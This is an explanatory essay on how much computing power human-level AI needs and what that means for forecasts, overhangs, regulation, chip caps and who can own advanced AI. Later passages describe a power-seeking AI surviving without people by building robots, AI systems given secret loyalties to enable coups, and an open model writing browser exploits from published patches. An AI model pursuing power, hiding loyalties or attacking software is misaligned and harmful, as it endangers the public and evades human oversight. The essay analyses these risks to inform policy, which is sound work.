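F is the number of operations the model performs per second of thinking. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of thinking each example takes. A model that answers customers' questions can learn from each reply within seconds or minutes, but a model learning how to master new professions might need examples lasting months. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her medium horizon is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. With 10¹⁴ examples, multiplying the three numbers gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

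| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes by age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large network, examples of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
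| Long horizon | Large network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the 10²⁴ operations of about 30 years of life by 1,000. She chose that factor partly because GPT-3 had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and partly because Christiano had found in a brief comparison that man-made devices tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to produce than natural ones. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, running at 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds,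 that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

She then cut off the bottom of her distributions, much as in the worked example. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP, which cost around $1 million. She argued that if so little were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, but less than 5% of each of the others.

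Cotra's cutoff isn't a strict lower bound. It covers only what researchers could have done with the methods of 2020, and she expected that better methods might eventually bring the requirement below 10²³. The cutoff also depends on companies noticing a profitable opportunity, and they could easily miss one that required an unknown algorithm.

To turn the requirement into dates, she had to forecast spending. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* reports that she assumed spending on the largest training run would double about every two years from 2025 to 2040, then level off at 1% of the largest national economy's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this, together with cheaper chips and better methods, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

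### Whether anyone can forecast the requirement

Yudkowsky rejects the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with an imaginary 1988 conversation between him and Moravec. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the supply of computing power, progress in understanding cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power a builder needs at a given level of understanding. People can extrapolate the supply from graphs, but progress in understanding is much harder to measure, and he writes that "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power each level of understanding requires.

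He illustrates this with a joke, a law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could predict the date of the disaster without knowing the current minimum. A requirement can also drop suddenly when someone finds a better method, as Karatsuba did for multiplication, and nobody could have predicted that from a graph of computer speeds.

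Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that a skilled enough builder could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by taking them one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always take a thousand sequential steps at once. This is a good reason to think the minimum is no higher than the brain's count, though it doesn't show how much lower it is. His other reason, that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, concerns the energy used per operation, not the number of operations thinking takes.

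In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky answers sceptics of Cotra's method in general and agrees with most of their criticisms. The method treats computing power as the only major obstacle, when suitable training data could be just as hard to get. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled, and a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make most of that computation unnecessary.

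Karnofsky still thinks the method can show which forecasts are hard to defend. On Cotra's projections, companies could afford almost any training run that anyone has imagined needing by 2060, and by 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation animal brains have ever done. He therefore put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036, he put it at at least 10%, but had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by then above 50%.

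The two ends of this range rest on different kinds of evidence. To argue that AI will probably arrive by some late date, a forecaster needs only an amount of computation that is likely to be enough, and biology offers some candidates. Arguing that it probably won't arrive soon requires a reason to think that small amounts are not enough. Karnofsky's reason was that long-horizon training, if necessary, would not be affordable by 2036. Yudkowsky's objection weakens this second argument much more than the first, because a better method could remove the need for such training.

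### How Cotra's forecast has held up

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040. She had come to think that AI could transform the economy without first doing every kind of scientific work, because automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that the forecasts she made about software engineering on 14 January already feel "much too conservative".

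Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the computation companies use multiplied by the gain from better methods. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI showed 10.7-fold growth. Efficiency grew threefold a year, and training computation grew 3.6-fold through hardware and spending alone, which matched the growth she had expected from all sources combined.

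Cotra had allowed for gains of only about 30% a year from better methods. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't directly test improvements on a system that nobody had built. She also said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Tom Davidson's economist-style update from 2023 added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It gives a date of 2030 when rerun with Epoch AI's figures.

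Gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. An error in the requirement matters less when growth is faster. At the higher rate, a tenfold error shifts the date by only about a year. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change Cotra's estimates.

A true minimum differs from her anchors because better methods could never get below it. Suppose companies can afford 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the methods of that year need 10³⁵. If affordable computation grows 3.6-fold a year and the requirement falls threefold a year, they meet after about 11.6 years, at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A proved minimum of 10²⁷ FLOP would not change that date. A minimum of 10³¹ FLOP would delay it by almost three years, until better hardware and higher spending made that much computation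 affordable.

The success of the corrected model doesn't settle the argument with Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten points out that the new paradigm he expected hasn't appeared and that progress has been smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, because researchers would look for a better approach if the current one was going to take that long. Today's shorter forecasts also put AI before the 2050s, though not for the reason he gave. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computing requirement was the hard part, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo built on Cotra's model by replacing that part with his own estimates.

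In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky later complained that Open Philanthropy had let forecasts like Cotra's guide its funding. A commenter who defended the organisation called the method the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches". He conceded that it relies on a strange premise with little evidence behind it, namely that the gap between natural and man-made things is roughly the same in very different fields. He blamed the late dates mainly on the model's failure to include AI's contribution to AI research. The rerun of Davidson's model suggests that this omission matters, but that underestimating progress in methods was also important.

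### Two models with a requirement built in

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI could change the economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of work, and the extra output funds further investment. Its rule linking computing power to the share of work AI can do draws on Moravec and Cotra.

GATE's minimum for runtime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP per year. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the speed of 380 RTX 4090s. If one AI worker needed that much, a cluster of 100,000 B200 chips could run about 6,000 workers. At Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it could run two million. A minimum like this therefore greatly affects how much work a given stock of chips can do, but it is an unproven assumption of the model. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to *AI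 Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make a much more pessimistic forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They start from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. They also define AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost, which they take to be $25 an hour. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and multiply the probabilities.

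| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

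The product is 0.4%. The 16% combines two estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think it 80% likely that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the brain's computation. They also think today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by at most two. AGI would then be affordable only if it needed a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. A bell curve with their spread puts the probability of that at 17%, close to their 16%.

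If we replace the forecast's estimate for the brain with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and leave everything else unchanged, the same calculation gives nearly 80% for this step. The final probability rises from 0.4% to only about 2%, because the other nine steps remain. Even if running AGI cost nothing, it would be just 2.5%. The forecast's conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the number of steps as on the computing requirement.

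They acknowledge that any forecast that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend theirs by saying that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and that they left out no alternative routes. That defence is hard to accept for the step about robots, since AI could transform the economy through office work and research first, though that wouldn't meet their definition. Their figure for the brain, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, has also become less useful as a guide to what AI needs. It is half the capacity of a cluster of 100,000 B200s. Today's models can complete some software tasks that take an expert more than a day, and they use a tiny fraction of that rate for each user.

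### Hardware that arrived on time

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would reach that speed by then. They did, but human-level AI didn't arrive. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Others who compared computers with the brain predicted dates from the late 2020s to about 2050.

| Forecast | Year made | Predicted date |
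|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec, revised | 1999 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil and Legg, separately | about 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Cotra (transformative AI) | 2020 | About 2050 |
| Davidson | 2023 | Early 2040s |
| GATE, median settings | 2025 | 2034 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a surprisingly good record, especially for the oldest forecasts, which it says hold up well against what others at the time would probably have said. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look plausible in 2026, but the method may not deserve the credit. The early forecasters asked when computers could run a mind, whereas training a model now takes far more computation than running one, so their dates could be about right because two errors cancelled out.

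Moravec's forecast date for human-level AI was wrong, but that doesn't prove that his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low. An RTX 4090 performs eight times as many operations per second as he thought necessary, and it still can't run a human-level AI with any existing program. Either human-level AI needs more computing power than he thought or nobody has written the right program yet, and we can't tell which from the missed date alone.

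### What forecasters use in 2026

Forecasters now have AI systems to measure, so they rely much less on comparisons with the brain. Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, asks how much effective compute a milestone will take. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which the project considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

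The main milestone in their forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is a narrower target than human-level AI, so this date isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

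*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate the requirement, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the second uses three numbers from Kokotajlo: AI currently doubles programmers' speed, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the milestone in spring 2028 without any estimate of what a brain computes.

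80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers similar evidence, including revenue, METR's results and the use of AI to build AI. Comparisons with the brain now appear mainly in models such as GATE and Davidson's, and in Cotra's idea that progress means moving towards a certain amount of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* questions even that idea, saying that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

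These newer forecasts don't contain a minimum either. They extrapolate how existing methods improve, so they could be much too late if someone discovers a far more efficient one. They could also be too early if the remaining tasks are unlike the ones AI has learned so far.

### Hardware overhang

If the right program turns out to need much less computing power than the world already has, its discovery could have sudden effects. This situation is called a hardware overhang. Chess had one in 1994, when an ordinary PC was probably fast enough to match Kasparov but nobody had written a program that good.

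The size of an overhang depends on how much compute each AI needs to run. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If memory were no obstacle, it could run 15,000 human-level AIs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each, 15 million at 10¹⁴ or 1.5 billion at 10¹². A proved minimum would therefore limit the overhang by capping the number of copies that could start work soon after a discovery. This may be its most useful role in a forecast, even if it couldn't help predict when the discovery would come.

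Some overhang is likely even if training the first human-level AI takes all the hardware its makers can get, because training an AI uses much more computation than running it. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same chips could run about 350,000 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each.

Some people use the idea to argue for developing AI faster. If the number of chips grows while software doesn't improve, a delay makes the eventual jump larger. If the number of chips doubles every year, finding the program three years later means eight times as many copies could run on the first day. Society would have less time to adapt, and developers would have less time to correct mistakes with weaker systems. Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2023, saying that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower because less of an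 overhang would have built up.

Companies buy chips largely because AI is useful and profitable, so faster progress in software leads to more chips. The argument wrongly assumes that the chip supply grows regardless of that progress. Governments could also slow chip production and AI training together, which would keep the overhang from growing. And a delay gives researchers more time to learn how to control powerful systems, which could matter more than making the jump smaller.

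Supporters of speed can reply that a pause is hard to enforce and that research would continue during it. Kaplan raised a similar worry about limits on perplexity, that laboratories would spend the wait finding better training methods. When the limit ended, they could apply several years of improvements at once. The overhang would then be in software as well as hardware.

How much hurrying could help also depends on the unknown computing requirement. If 10¹² FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level AI, the overhang is already enormous, and finding the program three years earlier would still leave it large. If the requirement is far above what anyone can afford, there is no overhang yet, and chips can accumulate for years without creating one. The case for haste is strongest if affordable hardware is only now reaching the requirement, but nobody can tell whether it is.

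## What a low or high minimum would mean for who can have advanced AI

The computing power needed to run a human-level AI affects who can own one. Suppose the minimum is 10¹⁴, 10¹⁷ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and someone has published a program that needs exactly that much.

| Minimum (FLOP/s) | Machines for one AI | Price of the chips | Cost per hour | Who owns that much today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1.2 RTX 4090s | $1,900 | 10 cents | People with gaming PCs |
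| 10¹⁷ | 50 B200s | $1.9 million | $48 | Universities, mid-sized companies, cloud providers |
| 10²⁰ | 50,000 B200s | $1.9 billion | $48,000 | A few technology companies and perhaps some governments |

An RTX 4090 cost $1,600 when it went on sale. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the price of 64 top data-centre cards at about 17 million yuan, or roughly $37,000 each, and the table uses that price for the B200. The hourly cost is the purchase price spread over five years of continuous use, plus electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out buildings, networks and staff, and assumes the chips have enough memory.

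In the lowest case, it would already be too late for anyone to ration human-level AI. Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly to individuals, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. In the middle case, an AI would cost about as much per hour as a skilled employee. In the highest case, hardly anyone would use an AI for work that a person could do. Most of the necessary machines would also be in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

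People who can't afford the hardware to run an advanced model can also rent access to one. The Chinese company Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At five tokens a second, a year of nonstop output would cost about $1,600, plus a charge for the text the model reads. But a provider can monitor its customers, refuse some requests or close an account. Owning the hardware matters most to people who can't accept those conditions, such as hospitals with confidential records or criminal gangs.

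### Cheaper for everyone, including the largest

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The first is an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to label 93% of ImageNet's pictures correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

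Suppose that training an AI with some new ability costs $10 billion at first and that the cost falls tenfold each year. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run can build the AI after one year, a company that spends $10 million can build it after three years, and a hobbyist who spends $10,000 can build it after six. By then, the larger company's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $1,000 trillion at the start. The company still has 100,000 times as much computation as the hobbyist, and it will probably be the first to discover the next new ability, including any dangerous one.

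In practice, the largest companies have increased their lead by spending more. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment from 2013 to 2021, and note that the leaders now keep many of their best methods secret. The lead shrinks when a developer publishes a model's parameters or a spy steals them. It also loses its value on tasks that leave little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. But in a lawsuit or on a stock exchange, where one side gains by beating the other, even a slight advantage can be worth a lot.

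Their model has no minimum. If there is one, further savings must eventually come from cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of AI chips' performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, with a minimum of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, someone with about $2,000 to spend would have to wait 20 years to run a human-level AI at home. With a minimum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the wait would be 40 years, but an ordinary card would probably never be enough, because Ho and colleagues estimate that a 450-watt card of conventional design can't get much beyond 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

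### Whether the gap closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the largest companies will lose most of their advantage even if they keep outspending everyone else. They use a standard formula for a language model's loss,

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because human text is never fully predictable.

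"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. For both, better methods make computation 2.8 times as effective each year, and cheaper hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar. Both start with 10²⁰ FLOP and a loss (prediction error) 0.85 above the lowest possible value. The gap between their losses peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million per run, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09, with the meek developer 0.10 above the lowest possible loss and the leader 0.01 above it.

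People who only want to run a model catch up faster than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year, so someone with a fixed budget can soon afford the best model available. Some market data fit this prediction. On the broad MMLU-Pro test, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best models at any price. The evidence on training is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues had to use the sizes of open models as a stand-in for training compute, and by that measure the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

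The main problem with the argument is its assumption that a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that can't do arithmetic gives the right answer a probability of 1/100, and a model that can do arithmetic gives it a probability of nearly 1. Their average losses then differ by less than 0.005, a small fraction of the gap that remains after ten years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that exponentially small differences in loss could hide large differences in ability, especially in contests, where an opponent looks for situations the other side handles badly.

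The formula also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that the text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion holds for that kind of training. This gap is serious because much of the leaders' progress in 2026 comes from reinforcement learning. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by learning from how their many customers react.

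Like Pilz and colleagues' model, the formula has no minimum, so it implies that any budget will eventually be enough for any level of ability. If human-level AI has a high minimum, developers with small budgets may have models that predict text almost as well as the leaders' models and still be unable to run a human-level mind.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly abilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading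 closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

| Comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Composite index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months |

The average in the second row comes from Epoch AI. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?* and suggest that some open models look better than they are because their developers had access to the test questions. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score with a private model well before they release one, so the true lag may also be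 longer for that reason.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in offensive cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since then, according to the institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters came out in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June. It did so even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before release, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

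Downloading such a model is much easier than running it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should need similar hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips to run it (爱范儿, *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用*, 2026). Just holding the parameters would take the memory of 25 well-equipped Mac minis, which would have no fast way to exchange data. 快刀青衣 estimates that the 64 chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a normal household supply provides.

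Memory limits who can run this model more than arithmetic does. The model uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so producing five tokens a second takes about 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly 1% of what an RTX 4090 can do. But its parameters would fill the memory of 65 such cards, so its owner needs the kind of hardware in the table's middle row. A low minimum in FLOP/s would therefore put human-level AI in private hands only if the program also needed little memory. Developers keep shrinking models, but those that fit on one gaming card lag further behind the leading models.

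### Laws that count training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in a law later that year.

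These thresholds work only while dangerous abilities take that much computation to produce. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could produce the same ability just below the European threshold in a year. At Ho and colleagues' slower rate of 2.7-fold a year, it would take 2.3 years. If a human lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a human-level AI, someone could eventually train one with far less computation than either threshold. Fifty B200s running at full speed could do that much computation in about four months.

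Regulators could lower the thresholds, and the European Commission has the power to change its own. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless models. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it would apply to anyone who left a single RTX 4090 training for two weeks. A proved minimum would help, because regulators could safely ignore every training run below it.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments will have to either monitor far more computers or regulate something else, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. Pilz and colleagues still favour overseeing the largest clusters, since new dangers will probably appear there first, but they expect this to address the worst risks only for a time. They want governments to make leading developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, so that society can prepare before smaller developers catch up. They also want cloud companies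 to check who their customers are. For abilities that defenders can't counter, they suggest controlling the physical ingredients of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and possibly banning some lines of research.

### Chip licences and treaty caps

Other rules limit who can use the chips. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centres outside China had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's chips without importing them. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

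The long-run effect of such a rule depends on the minimum computing power that human-level AI needs. Suppose the rule left a country with only 1% of the capacity of the largest known data centre, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. (China has far more than that.) The country could run 150,000 human-level AIs if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only 150 if each needed 10¹⁷. At 10²⁰, it couldn't run even one at human speed. If the requirement were 10¹⁴, the rule would slow training and limit the number of copies, but it couldn't keep the technology out of the country.

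Some proposed treaties would cap the number of chips that anyone may hold without inspection. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a limit of eight of 2024's most advanced graphics chips. A draft treaty from MIRI, the institute where both work, sets the limit at 16 H100s. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If memory weren't an obstacle, they could run 80 human-level AIs that each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If one AI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they could run it at about a twelfth of human speed. If it needed 10²⁰, they would take 34 years to run it through a single day's thinking.

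The cap would therefore work well in the highest case and fail completely in the lowest. It would leave little margin in the middle case, where eight chips could run a human-level AI at full speed in a little over two years if better methods cut the requirement threefold each year. Owners could also link several permitted machines, which is a reason to set the cap well below the amount considered dangerous. To counter falling requirements, Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and the MIRI draft also restricts such research. That would slow the fall, but governments would find a ban on research harder to enforce than a ban on chips. If someone proved that the minimum is high, governments could set a cap that no discovery would make obsolete, and they would have much less reason to restrict research.

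### Whether it is enough for the largest to stay ahead

All of these rules assume that it matters how much an individual or a small group can do. One objection is that only relative ability matters. If a gaming PC can run a mind like von Neumann's, a large data centre can run something far more capable, and responsible owners could use it to protect everyone else.

Pilz and colleagues describe how a leading company's AI could find weaknesses in software and help repair them before weaker models found the same ones. Even if the attackers' models were equally good, the company could run many more copies. But they don't expect this defense to work everywhere. For example, a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

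Byrnes rejects the objection in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Making and releasing a new deadly virus takes a certain level of ability, and he thinks one AI, or a few, with von Neumann's talent for science could probably do it. A much smarter AI in somebody else's data centre doesn't change that unless its owners use it to make the world more resilient. They might fail to coordinate, face a threat that is much easier to carry out than to stop, or not try. He compares this to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which the world's many intelligent people and powerful institutions still haven't banned and a few of them support.

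Cybersecurity offers a partial test of Byrnes's argument. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the weakness each fix repaired and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 was more than half a year behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but it succeeded because the task required a fixed level of ability. This supports the argument, but the fixes already existed, so the browser's developers could prevent such attacks by delivering them sooner.

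Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October". He cites a report that emergency response teams were strained, and reads this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. A lag of a few months gives software defenders some useful time, but it gives much less to people who need to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

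Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger for biology than for software, but it leaves out that an AI on a private PC would still need a laboratory, materials and someone or something to do the physical work. Governments could restrict those even if they couldn't restrict the AI. But the restrictions would have to work against everyone who could run such an AI, which at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could be millions of people.

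The minimum also affects whether an AI could survive without people. A power-seeking AI would have little reason to destroy civilisation if it depended on people for electricity and spare parts. Byrnes imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one computer, a solar cell and one robot, which builds a second robot from salvaged car parts. The two robots then become four, and the four become eight. If each mind runs on a gaming graphics card, the first one needs about 500 watts. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would need 50 megawatts and replacements for 50,000 advanced chips, so the scenario would not work.

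### Wide access and concentrated power

A low minimum would also bring large benefits. At 10 cents an hour, a rural clinic could have an AI with a doctor's knowledge that worked offline. Gundlach and colleagues expect powerful AI to become about as common as computers if present trends continue, which would let much of the world's population share in the productivity gains. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. Pilz and colleagues add that individuals and small research groups have a wider range of interests than companies, so they would probably find uses that no company would pay for.

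Owning a machine also protects its user from the supplier. A company that controls the only human-level AI can raise its price, change its behaviour or withdraw it. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Within four days it had 133 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, according to *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest, since people who download a model as large as Kimi K3 have to buy chips or rent a cloud provider's machines to run it.

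If only a few organisations can run human-level AI, everyone else has to deal with them from a weaker position. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes two new sources of inequality, people's ability to delegate work to AI agents on a large scale and the contests that agents conduct for them. A tenant whose landlord can put a thousand AI lawyers on a case is worse off than one whose landlord has a single human lawyer. Gundlach and colleagues see some value in a period when only large organisations have the best models, because those organisations can learn to handle the models safely before others get them. But they also warn that small groups could use this period to accumulate power.

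The most serious danger is a seizure of political power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, argues that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Developers could also give these systems secret loyalties that later users would have trouble detecting.

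How many AIs each owner can run matters as well as who owns them. The largest known data centre could run 15 million human-level AIs if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only 15 if each needed 10²⁰, too few to replace an army or a civil service. At 10¹⁷ it could run thousands, while most people would have none of their own. At 10¹⁴ many people could run one at home, but the data centre's owner could still run millions. A low minimum would therefore give far more people some protection and independence without making them equal to the largest owners.

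Private use would be hardest to prevent in that lowest case. Byrnes thinks that if a gaming PC is enough for human-level AI, the technology will be impossible to govern without something like totalitarian surveillance. A government that inspected every private computer might prevent some catastrophes, but it would also have the kind of control over its citizens that people fear from concentrated AI.
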